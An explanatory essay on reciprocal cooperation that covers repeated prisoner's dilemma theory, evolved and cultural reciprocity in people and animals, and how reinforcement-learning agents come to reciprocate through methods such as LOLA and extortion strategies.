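# Reciprocal cooperation in learned AI agents, and how trained dispositions differ from inherited ones

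## The games and strategies in which reciprocity is studied

Reciprocity means cooperating with those who cooperate and withholding cooperation from those who do not. People reciprocate with neighbours, colleagues and trading partners. Natural selection shaped this tendency, and culture and upbringing then modified it. Some AI agents also reciprocate, including programs that learn games by trial and error and systems built on language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Their tendency comes from training. This difference in origin affects how easily someone can change the tendency afterwards and how much a partner can learn about it before dealing with the agent.

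Game theorists and biologists call it direct reciprocity when a player treats a partner according to how that partner treated the player, and indirect reciprocity when the player goes by how the partner treated others. Most research on both uses a few very small games, most commonly the prisoner's dilemma.

### A single round of the prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked on the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the mathematician Albert Tucker gave it its name and its story about two arrested suspects. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). T ("temptation") is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R ("reward") for mutual cooperation, P ("punishment") for mutual defection, and S ("sucker") for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The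 most common values in the literature are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, according to *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, and the examples below use them.

| A player's payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. So defecting earns more whatever the partner does, and two players who both see this end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that each player has to know only their own payoffs, and nothing about the partner's reasoning. The argument also doesn't assume selfishness, because the numbers stand for whatever the player cares about. Someone who would hate to exploit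 a cooperator values that outcome at less than 5 and may not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate. Researchers usually add the condition 2R > T + S (here, 6 > 5). Without it, two players could do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

### Repeated play

When the same two players meet repeatedly, a player can make its move depend on earlier moves. In the standard model, each round is followed by another with probability δ, the continuation probability, so the expected length of the game is 1/(1 − δ) rounds. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, sets δ to 0.8, which gives five rounds on average. Because the game may end before a future round is played, a payoff one round ahead is weighted by δ, a payoff two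 rounds ahead by δ², and so on.

Take a partner who plays grim trigger, that is, who cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects for ever. Cooperating throughout against this partner earns R in every round, R/(1 − δ) in total. Defecting earns T once and at best P from then on, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is the better choice when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

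With the usual payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so two grim-trigger players can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 50%.

Tit-for-tat, the simple strategy that won Robert Axelrod's two well-known computer tournaments, cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Its punishment is milder, and this opens a loophole that grim trigger does not have. A player can defect, accept one round of punishment while cooperating, and then defect again on a partner who has gone back to cooperating. The payoffs run T, S, T, S and so on, worth (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Since 1 − δ² equals (1 − δ)(1 + δ), steady cooperation is at least as good when R(1 + δ) ≥ T + δS, or

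δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

With these payoffs, that threshold is 2/3. Tit-for-tat has to meet both conditions, and the second is stricter. At δ = 0.6, for instance, steady cooperation is worth 7.5 points. Permanent defection is worth only 6.5, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation, but tit-for-tat can't, because alternating between defection and cooperation against it is worth about 7.8.

Both thresholds determine when cooperation can last once it exists, but not whether players ever reach it. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium at any δ, because neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues note that the bad equilibrium remains alongside the good one under every cooperation mechanism they tested.

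### A known last round

The coin toss is essential to this model. If both players knew that they would play exactly ten rounds, they would defect in round ten, as they would in a single round, because there would be no future to protect. They would also defect in round nine, knowing that nothing they did there could alter round ten, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. Kavka observed in 1983 that even a known upper limit on the number of rounds is enough to start it, and mortal players surely have such a limit. A constant δ avoids this result only because it leaves some chance, however small, of another round after any given one.

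How seriously to take this proof is disputed. The proof assumes that each player is certain the other is rational, certain that the other is equally certain, and so on. It also assumes that they stay certain despite contrary evidence. A player who has watched a partner cooperate eight times must still expect defection in round nine. A slight suspicion that the partner might reward cooperation can make cooperating sensible for most of the game, and people behave accordingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds.

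### Strategies as five numbers

A strategy for the repeated game must specify what to do after every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Researchers therefore often study memory-one strategies, which depend only on the last round. Five probabilities define such a strategy. One is the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the other four are the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. These outcomes are written with the player's own move first, as CC, CD (the player cooperated and the partner defected), DC and DD.

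| Strategy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | g | 1 | g |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) and *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) use the same four-number code for the later rounds. Grim trigger needs to remember only the previous round. It defects after the first betrayal, then keeps defecting because its rule is to defect after either outcome that includes its own defection. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff (5 or 3) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0).

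Tit-for-tat and its generous variant respond only to the partner's last move, so two rates describe their play after the first round. The reciprocation rate is how often a player cooperates after its partner cooperated, and the forgiveness rate is how often it cooperates after its partner defected. For tit-for-tat, these rates are 1 and 0. An observer can estimate both for any agent by counting moves, without knowing how the agent works, and Tewolde and colleagues did this for language models. The two rates leave out information when a player's choice also depends on its own last move. For example, win-stay-lose-shift cooperates after mutual cooperation but keeps defecting against an unconditional cooperator once it has defected, and a single reciprocation rate would average these two cases.

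William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that the long-run payoff of a memory-one player, which remembers only the previous round, against any opponent, however elaborate, equals its payoff against some memory-one opponent. *From extortion to generosity* (2013) relies on this result to limit its analysis to memory-one strategies. A longer memory can still help a player who has to judge whether a defection was deliberate. Press and Dyson's work also revealed extortion strategies, which make cooperation the partner's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gain.

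### One mistaken defection

So far the players have made no errors. Now let two tit-for-tat players cooperate until one of them defects by accident in round 2.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | C | D (mistake) | C | D | C |
| Second player | C | C | D | C | D |

After an error, each player copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting until another error occurs. Each now averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. The next error may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Over a long game the four outcomes become equally frequent, so the average falls to (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins. This holds for any error rate above zero and below one half, though a low rate delays the decline.

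Generous tit-for-tat ends the chain of retaliation by having a player who has just suffered a defection cooperate anyway with probability g. In each round of the chain, exactly one player has just suffered a defection, and if that player cooperates, both are cooperating again. With g = 1/3, the original mistake leads to two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes.

More generosity would end feuds sooner, but it also invites exploitation. Against a generous player in a very long game, someone who always defects averages 5g + (1 − g) points, which exceeds the 3 points from cooperating once g passes 1/2. Someone who defects only occasionally gains T − R = 2 each time and loses R − S = 3 in the next round only if the partner retaliates. Deterring this requires 3(1 − g) to be at least 2, so g can be no higher than 1/3. Per Molander derived both limits in 1985, and the lower one sets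 the recommended generosity. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints 25 per cent for these payoffs, but the formula it quotes gives one third.) The limit is lower still if the game may end soon. At δ = 0.8, the same calculation allows a player to forgive only one defection in six.

Win-stay-lose-shift repairs errors in another way. After an accidental defection, both players defect once, then both switch back to cooperation because the result was poor. This punishment is very light. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a deliberate defector collects 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation, but receives the larger amount first, so the strategy narrowly fails to deter defection at any δ below 1. Grim trigger is the strongest deterrent, but it cannot repair errors, so one accidental defection ends cooperation permanently. Because errors matter this much, Nowak's simulations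 never let the probability of cooperating reach exactly 0 or 1. In many of them the lowest value is 0.0001, so even the strategies most inclined to defect occasionally cooperate.

### Public goods, punishment and donations

The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. In the three-player version that Tewolde and colleagues used, the payoffs work as if each player held one unit and could put it into a common pot, which grows by half and is then split equally among the three. A contributed unit thus returns only half a unit to its contributor. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 1.5 units, but a lone free-rider ends with 2 while the contributors get 1 each.

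Withholding a contribution is a poor way to respond to a free-rider because it also hurts the other contributors. Many experiments therefore add costly punishment, in which players see what each person contributed and can then give up some of their own payoff to reduce that of a chosen player. This creates a second dilemma, because everyone benefits when someone punishes free-riders, but each player would rather leave the punishing to others.

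In the donor game, or donation game, one player decides whether to pay a cost c so that another receives a larger benefit b. When two players can each donate to the other, the result is a simplified prisoner's dilemma with T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Both thresholds for δ then equal c/b, so reciprocity works when the chance of another round is at least c/b. The game also suits research on reputation, because a donor can meet a new recipient every time and decide based on how that recipient has treated others.

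### Dispositions, and how training produces them

A disposition here means a stable tendency to respond in a certain way, such as cooperating with those who cooperated. The term implies nothing about feelings. The five numbers that define tit-for-tat describe a disposition completely, at least within its game. Descriptions are less exact outside such games. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argued that cooperativeness belongs to whole patterns of behaviour and comes in degrees. No single step counts as defection in their apple-collecting game, so they measured how often an agent fired a beam that could temporarily remove its rival from the game.

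Inherited dispositions are those that people or animals have through genetic evolution, and trained dispositions are those that an AI agent gets from its training data, rewards or fine-tuning.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into a choice of action. The agents that Leibo and colleagues trained estimated the long-run reward from each action in each situation. They mostly took the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes moved at random in case another action brought more reward. The share of random moves fell from all of them at the start of training to one in ten. Whether these agents came to share the apples or attack their rivals, they did so because it had brought them reward, not because anyone had programmed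 them to.

A language model starts differently, with training to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This training sets the numerical weights that determine the model's output. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights further with a narrower aim. Developers may supply examples of the replies they want, or they may score the model's own replies and apply reinforcement learning to the scores. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so an instruction to act generously influences the model only while it is part of the text the model is working from. Tewolde and colleagues see a drawback in relying on either fine-tuning or prompting for cooperation, because both require a user or model provider who wants a cooperative agent in the first place.

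## Reciprocity as people inherited it

The standard account of how genetic evolution could lead people to return favours comes from the biologist Robert Trivers. Biologists could already explain sacrifice for relatives, who carry copies of the same genes. *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (Trivers, 1971) addresses help between individuals who are not close relatives.

His example is a drowning man who has a one-in-two chance of dying if no one helps. A passer-by who jumps in runs a one-in-twenty risk of drowning, in which case both die. If the two never meet again, the passer-by gains nothing from taking the risk. But suppose their positions are later reversed and the man returns the favour. Each has then faced a one-in-twenty risk twice, once as rescuer and once as rescued, and so has exchanged a 50 per cent chance of death for one of about 10 per cent.

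The exchange fails if the rescued man doesn't return the favour, so Trivers looked for conditions under which failing to return it would leave him worse off. Individuals must live long enough to need help many times and keep dealing with the same few partners, and partners must be about equally able to help one another. In the donation game's condition, δ ≥ c/b, long lives and lasting partnerships raise δ, and a favour that takes little from the giver and helps the receiver a lot lowers c/b.

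### Gratitude, anger and guilt

Trivers thought subtle cheats, who always return slightly less than they received, were a harder problem than partners who never give anything back, who are easy to spot. He proposed that several human emotions evolved to regulate exchange with subtle cheats. Gratitude prompts repayment, and he expected it to depend on both how much the giver gave up and how much the receiver gained. Anger stops the person who was cheated from continuing to give, and it threatens the cheat with a loss. This would help explain why people get furious over small injustices, since small shortfalls add up over a lifetime. Guilt leads the cheat to make amends before the partner leaves.

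Gratitude and anger correspond loosely to the two halves of tit-for-tat, returning cooperation and retaliating against defection. Guilt adds a way to recover from mistakes, which tit-for-tat lacks. When a mistaken defection sets two tit-for-tat players retaliating against each other, the one at fault could end the feud by accepting a single retaliation and cooperating anyway. Emotion Researcher's *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* collects psychological findings that fit this role. People prone to guilt cooperate more and break fewer norms, and people who feel guilty apologise, give gifts and accept punishment. These findings show that guilt repairs relationships today, but they are weaker evidence that it evolved to do so.

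### Why a trait spread and what moves its owner

Biologists distinguish an ultimate explanation, which gives the reason selection favoured a trait, from a proximate one, which describes the mechanism in the individual. Someone eats cake because it tastes sweet, which is the proximate explanation. The ultimate explanation is that ancestors who liked sugar got more energy and left more descendants, but the eater need not be thinking about descendants.

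Likewise, a person who helps a friend move house may feel only affection and expect nothing back. That affection can be sincere even if Trivers's theory correctly explains why people evolved to feel it. Similarly, reward explains why a trained agent's weights came to favour cooperation, but not what computation produces its next move. Both inherited and trained dispositions can keep operating where the original benefit is absent.

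### Reciprocity in other animals

Trivers meant his theory to cover other species too, and he discussed fish that clean parasites off larger fish. Clear cases in animals have been hard to find. One of the better ones involves flycatchers, small birds that gather to drive away owls. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment in which each pair had received help from one set of neighbours and none from another. Both sets of neighbours then needed help against an owl. Of 32 pairs, 30 joined the neighbours who had helped them, 2 stayed at their own nest, and none joined the neighbours who had not helped.

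Vampire bats are the textbook example of reciprocity. A bat that fails to feed can starve within about three days, and roost-mates sometimes regurgitate blood for it. Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson (2013) withheld food from 20 captive bats, one at a time, on 48 days over two years. The amount of food a bat had received from another predicted how much it gave that bat far better than relatedness did. Donors also started the feeding more often than recipients, which counts against the idea that hungry bats pester others into giving.

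Sceptics accept that help flows both ways but question whether one bat's help depends on the other's. Two bats that roost together and groom each other may share food in both directions without either responding to the last donation. To establish strict reciprocity, an experimenter would have to make one bat withhold food and then see its partner give less. Sceptics also doubt that most animals can remember who gave how much, or wait long enough for repayment. Simpler rules can produce similar behaviour. In *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats*, Rutte and Taborsky (2007) trained female rats to pull a stick that delivered food to a partner. Rats that had recently received help pulled more often for a partner they had never met, which required them only to register that someone had helped them. Rutte and Taborsky also called the experimental evidence for direct reciprocity in animals controversial.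 The flycatcher result is hard to explain without some memory of who helped, but a few such cases don't show that reciprocity is common in nature.

### How people play repeated games

Evidence for direct reciprocity in people is much stronger, and the best evidence comes from games played for money. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette (2011) had students play many repeated prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners, at a continuation probability of 0.5 or 0.75. They fixed T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12, and set R at 32, 40 or 48. These values let them test two thresholds.

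The first is the grim-trigger threshold for δ, above which cooperation can last once both players expect it. The second allows for doubt about the partner. Suppose a player thinks it equally likely that the partner plays grim trigger or always defects. Playing grim trigger is then the better choice when

δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S).

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, this threshold is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the first.

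| Reward for mutual cooperation | δ at which cooperation can last | δ at which it pays despite even odds of a defector |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Below the first threshold, cooperation faded as the students gained experience. It also stayed low when δ passed only the first threshold. When δ passed both, cooperation sometimes took hold. Most play fitted a few simple strategies, mainly always defect and tit-for-tat, but also grim trigger. People are therefore quite sensitive to the chance of another round, and many defect even when cooperation could be sustained.

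Dal Bó (2005) found that players cooperated more in games that might end after any round than in games of the same average length whose last round everyone knew. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) found that, when players know which round is the last, the first defection comes earlier as they gain experience, but the change is so slow that cooperation can survive in the opening rounds of a long game. Backward induction therefore predicts how people's play changes with experience better than it predicts how they play at first.

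It is less certain how well these laboratory results transfer to ordinary life. *Observational evidence that economic reciprocity pervades self-organized food co-operatives* points out that experimenters usually recruit strangers and give them a clear choice between cooperating and defecting, whereas people who share real tasks often know each other.

### Paying to punish strangers

Trivers's theory depends on repeated dealings, yet people also cooperate with strangers and spend money to punish them. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) compared public goods games with and without costly punishment. Between 53 and 75 per cent of players contributed nothing in the last round of the games without punishment. When punishment was allowed, players punished free-riders even though they gained no money by it, and they punished more harshly the further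 someone fell below the group's standard.

In 2002 the same two economists published a stricter test with 240 students. Each member of a group of four received 20 units of money and could invest any number in a common project. Each invested unit paid 0.4 units to every member, so the group received 1.6 in total while the investor lost 0.6. In the rounds with punishment, a player could spend one unit to take three from someone else. The experimenters regrouped the players after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. If punishment improved a player's behaviour, only that player's future partners could benefit, not the punisher.

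About 84 per cent of students punished anyway at least once, and in roughly three quarters of all punishments an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. Contributions rose when punishment was possible and declined when it was not. Fehr and Gächter called the students' behaviour altruistic punishment and traced it to anger, which students reported when asked to imagine meeting a free-rider. Others who reanalysed the data argued that players were trying to reduce inequality. The two motives are hard to separate in this experiment because a free-rider also earns the most.

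### The Delton model of generosity in one-shot encounters

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, argued that direct reciprocity can account for generosity even towards a stranger one will never meet again. Such generosity cannot be repaid by the stranger, but they argued that it is worth the risk because nobody can know for certain that a first meeting is also the last.

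They simulated a population of 500 agents, paired at random in each generation. Some pairs played a single round and the rest played a repeated game with continuation probability w, the same quantity as δ. In each round an agent could give up c = 1 of its own payoff to provide its partner with a benefit b. Before playing, each agent saw a number as a clue to the type of game, drawn from one of two overlapping bell curves, with higher numbers more common in repeated games. The agent then chose between tit-for-tat and permanent defection for the whole encounter. Agents with higher total payoffs had more offspring on average, and offspring inherited their parent's settings with occasional small mutations. Each simulation ran for 10,000 generations.

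In the first set of simulations by Delton and colleagues, agents judged the type of game as accurately as the clue and the base rates allowed. Selection acted on how they responded to that judgement, including how likely they were to cooperate when they believed a game was one-shot. In the first generation, this probability was close to zero, the textbook answer. In one case, b = 3, half the games were one-shot, and a belief that a game was one-shot was wrong 16 per cent of the time. Agents evolved to cooperate in 87 per cent of the games they believed to be one-shot when repeated games averaged 5 rounds, and in 96 per cent when they averaged 10. Even when the belief was wrong only 7 per cent of the time, agents cooperated in 47 per cent of the games they believed to be one-shot if repeated games averaged 10 rounds.

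A short calculation explains why. Let q be the chance that a game is repeated although it looks one-shot, and p the chance that the partner in such a game plays tit-for-tat. Cooperation that goes unreturned loses c. Cooperation that meets a willing partner in a repeated game earns (b − c)/(1 − w), while defecting on that partner earns b once. Weighing these outcomes by their probabilities, cooperation is the better choice when

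q × p × w(b − c)/(1 − w) > c.

With b = 3 and an average of 10 rounds (w = 0.9), the left-hand side is 18 × q × p, so the condition is met if the chance that the game is repeated and the partner is willing, both together, is at least about 5.6 per cent. With an average of 5 rounds, the required chance is 12.5 per cent.

In the second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, and selection instead changed how much evidence they needed before concluding that a game was one-shot. They evolved to need a great deal. With the same modest benefits, they cooperated in about 60 per cent of one-shot games and defected in only 1 per cent of repeated ones. Generosity therefore evolved whether selection could alter the agents' motives or their beliefs. It still evolved, though more weakly, when Delton and colleagues made agents defect by accident one time in twenty and replaced tit-for-tat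 with the unforgiving grim trigger. It failed to evolve mainly when games were short and benefits were small, conditions under which reciprocity itself could not evolve.

The result depends on the agents having so few options. An agent that wrongly defects in the first round loses all the later exchanges, because its only alternative to tit-for-tat is to defect for ever. A more cautious agent could defect once and then cooperate if its partner had cooperated. Against tit-for-tat, it would lose only the benefit withheld in the second round. With the numbers above, that expected loss is smaller than what the agent saves by defecting first, so caution would beat immediate generosity among tit-for-tat players. Grim trigger would punish the cautious agent much more severely. The model shows that uncertainty can favour generosity to strangers, but how much generosity it predicts depends on how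 readily partners forgive an initial defection.

### Selection between groups

A rival explanation starts from what its supporters call strong reciprocity, people's readiness to cooperate and to punish cheats at a personal loss, even when they can get nothing in return. Within a group, punishers do worse than cooperators who don't punish, but a group with many punishers may sustain cooperation, prosper and displace groups without them. Robert Boyd and colleagues (2003) added that punishers lose little once they are common, because few people then risk defecting. Even weak competition between groups can then outweigh the punishers' disadvantage.

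Group selection needs differences between groups, and the usual objection is that migration erodes these differences by mixing genes. The objection has less force for cultural differences, which can persist despite steady migration if newcomers adopt local norms. Selection between groups can then act on those norms. *The nature of human altruism (2003)* concludes that the gene-based theories of the time could not explain important patterns of human altruism, and points instead to cultural evolution and gene-culture coevolution.

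Defenders of individual selection reply that anonymous one-shot dealings were rare among our ancestors, so generosity in the laboratory is an old disposition misapplied to a new setting. Supporters of strong reciprocity object that people do adjust to the setting and cooperate more when they expect to meet again. Delton and colleagues answer that people can make this adjustment and still be generous in one-shot games. Their agents distinguish one-shot from repeated games as well as the evidence allows, but are generous in both because one of the two possible mistakes is much more harmful than the other. They add that the beliefs about anonymity people report to an experimenter may not guide their choices, since even pictures of eyes can make people more generous.

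Delton and colleagues' model doesn't explain the Fehr and Gächter result, however. An agent in the model deals with one partner at a time, and it can stop cooperating with a defector but cannot give up some of its own payoff to harm one. Delton and colleagues claim only that direct reciprocity is one of the forces behind human generosity, which is consistent with selection between groups having shaped punishment.

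### What culture adds

Differences between societies show how far upbringing and local custom can modify whatever people inherit. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. In this game one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers tended to be higher in societies that traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation for their living. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players refused offers of more than half, perhaps because a large gift there creates a debt.

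Punishment varies as well. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) ran the public goods game with students in 16 cities. Players everywhere punished free-riders, but in some cities, including Athens and Muscat, many also punished people who had contributed generously. Punishment raised cooperation much less in those places.

*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* reports that people favour their compatriots to a similar degree across the countries studied, and suggests that cultural evolution may do more to explain differences in how people treat strangers generally. Trivers had allowed for such variation. He expected selection to leave the emotions involved in exchange open to learning, because what counts as a fair return depends on local conditions.

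### What twin studies measure

Twin studies estimate how much of the variation between people in one population is associated with genetic differences. David Cesarini and colleagues (2008) had Swedish and American twins play the trust game, in which one player decides how much money to send, the experimenter triples it, and the recipient decides how much to return. The amount sent measures trust, and the amount returned measures willingness to reciprocate.

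Identical twins share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If identical twins behave more alike than fraternal twins, this suggests a genetic influence. The simplest estimate of heritability doubles the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins, so correlations of 0.3 and 0.2 would give 20 per cent. Cesarini and colleagues used a more elaborate model and estimated heritability at 10 to 20 per cent for trust and a little under 20 per cent for returning money. Most of the remaining variation came from influences that twins did not share, which include chance and measurement error. The method assumes that if identical twins grow up in more similar environments than fraternal twins, this does not affect how they play.

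A heritability of 20 per cent means that genetic differences account for a fifth of the variation in cooperation within one population, not that genes produce a fifth of each person's cooperation. The figure can change if people's circumstances become more or less alike. It is also weak evidence of whether natural selection produced the disposition. Nearly everyone is born with two legs because of their genes, yet the heritability of leg number is close to zero, since most people with fewer lost a leg to accident or disease. A tendency to reciprocate that everyone inherited would likewise add nothing to the estimate. Even a strongly heritable trait can change with the environment, as height did when better nutrition made whole populations taller.

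## How self-interested learning agents come to reciprocate

An agent that learns by reinforcement acquires its disposition within a single training run, from the rewards it collects. Two agents rewarded only with their own payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma would do well to play tit-for-tat, but if they start with random play, they usually end up always defecting. Some changes to the training lead them to reciprocate instead, even though each agent's reward is still only its own payoff.

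### Why naive learners defect

A naive learner improves its own payoff while treating the other player as a fixed part of the environment. Let θ₁ stand for the numbers that define agent 1's strategy, such as the five cooperation probabilities of a memory-one player. Let V₁ be the total payoff that agent 1 can expect, which depends on both agents' strategies, θ₁ and θ₂. After each batch of play, agent 1 changes its strategy by the rule

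θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁.

The gradient ∇₁V₁ lists how much V₁ would rise for a small increase in each of agent 1's numbers, and α sets the size of the step. Agent 2 updates θ₂ in the same way, using V₂.

Whether a step leads towards cooperation depends on how the partner plays at that moment. Take a partner with reciprocation rate p and forgiveness rate q. In a very long game, steady cooperation against this partner earns 3p points a round, while steady defection earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Cooperation is the better of the two only when

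3p > 1 + 4q.

An untrained partner that tosses a coin in every round has p = q = 1/2, so cooperating with it earns 1.5 points and defecting earns 3. If p and q were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, cooperating would earn more with only one partner in six. The first learning steps therefore usually lead towards defection, which leaves the other agent worse off. Once an agent's reciprocation rate falls below 1/3, its partner earns more by defecting, whatever the forgiveness rate.

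The naive learner counts later rounds, because V₁ includes them all. It ignores only that the partner is learning too, and that the partner's next strategy will depend partly on how agent 1 plays now. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of naive learners in 50 runs, with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 for T, R, P and S. The agents averaged −1.98 a round, almost exactly the −2 for mutual defection.

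### LOLA and the partner's next step

Foerster and colleagues proposed a different rule, which they called LOLA after the title of their paper. It was an early method of opponent shaping, which means choosing one's behaviour with regard to how it changes what the other player learns. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take one naive learning step, η∇₂V₂, where η is the partner's step size. It then improves the payoff it would get after that step. For small steps this gives

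θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁ + αη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first two terms are the naive learner's rule. In the last term, ∇₂V₁ measures how agent 1's payoff would change if the partner's strategy changed, and it generally points towards more cooperation by the partner. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's strategy would alter the direction of the partner's next step. Their product moves agent 1 towards strategies that lead the partner to learn behaviour that benefits agent 1.

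The condition 3p > 1 + 4q, with p and q now standing for agent 1's own rates, shows why this favours tit-for-tat. Raising p by 0.1 makes steady cooperation worth 0.3 points more per round to the partner, and lowering q by 0.1 makes steady defection worth 0.4 points less. Both changes make the partner more likely to learn cooperation. A naive learner ignores this effect because it treats the partner's strategy as fixed.

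With the same payoffs as before, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, close to the −1 for mutual cooperation, and most learned something like tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues also tested them in a game where two agents, one red and one blue, collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gains a point for any coin it takes, but the other agent loses two points if the coin was its colour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour.

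These results relied on access to the partner's internal parameters, which a rival would not normally disclose. When LOLA agents had to estimate the parameters from the partner's moves, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60 per cent. LOLA also assumes that the partner is a naive learner, and *COLA* (2022) points out that this makes it inconsistent whenever the partner learns in any other way. When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other will not try to shape its learning, so it was unclear why they cooperated.

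When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA agent with a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners paired with each other, but the LOLA agent gained more. Later work took this unequal cooperation as its starting point for explaining LOLA's success.

### Extortion

The extortion strategies that Press and Dyson discovered lead to unequal cooperation of this kind. According to *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, they first proved that a player who remembers only the last round can force a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the partner does. In their example, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the extorter cooperates with probability 11/13 after CC, 1/2 after CD, 7/26 after DC and 0 after DD. This keeps the extorter's average gain over the mutual-defection payoff (P = 1) at three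 times the partner's.

The table shows how this works. The third column gives the change in the extorter's probability of cooperating from this round to the next, where this round counts as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected. The last column gives the extorter's surplus in this round minus three times the partner's surplus.

| Last round, extorter's move first | Probability of cooperating next | Change | Extorter's surplus − 3 × partner's |
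|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| CD | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| DC | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

In every row, the change is 1/26 of the number in the last column. Over a very long game the changes must average zero, because the extorter's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever. The last column must then average zero too, so the extorter's surplus is three times the partner's. The partner's moves affect the size of the two surpluses, but not their ratio.

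Against this strategy, a partner that always defects ends up with 1 point a round. If the partner always cooperates, the game alternates irregularly between CC (7/11 of rounds) and DC (4/11). The partner then averages 3 × 7/11, about 1.91 points, and the extorter averages (3 × 7 + 5 × 4)/11, about 3.73. Their surpluses are 0.91 and 2.73. A partner that improves its own payoff will therefore learn to cooperate, even though the extorter gains more from this cooperation.

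People can respond in the same way. In the experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs. When the game was long and people knew they faced a program, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

### How mutual extortion turns into cooperation

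Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, showed how extortion can lead to cooperation. They built on methods from around 2022 that extend the period over which an agent counts its rewards. Play is divided into episodes, each a complete repeated game, and a naive partner updates its strategy after every episode. A learning-aware agent updates only after a whole series of episodes, and it maximises its total reward over the series. If its play in an early episode teaches the partner to cooperate, that total includes the benefit in later episodes. The agent doesn't need to know the partner's learning rule.

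In a prisoner's dilemma simple enough for exact calculation, the learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even when they started out always defecting. Meulemans and colleagues then trained two extortionate agents against each other, and both became cooperative.

Two copies of Press and Dyson's extorter playing each other show why. Each one's surplus must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so each gets 1 point a round. If either switched to always cooperating, it would get 1.91. Each extorter's strategy rewards the other for cooperating more, so cooperation grows as both respond.

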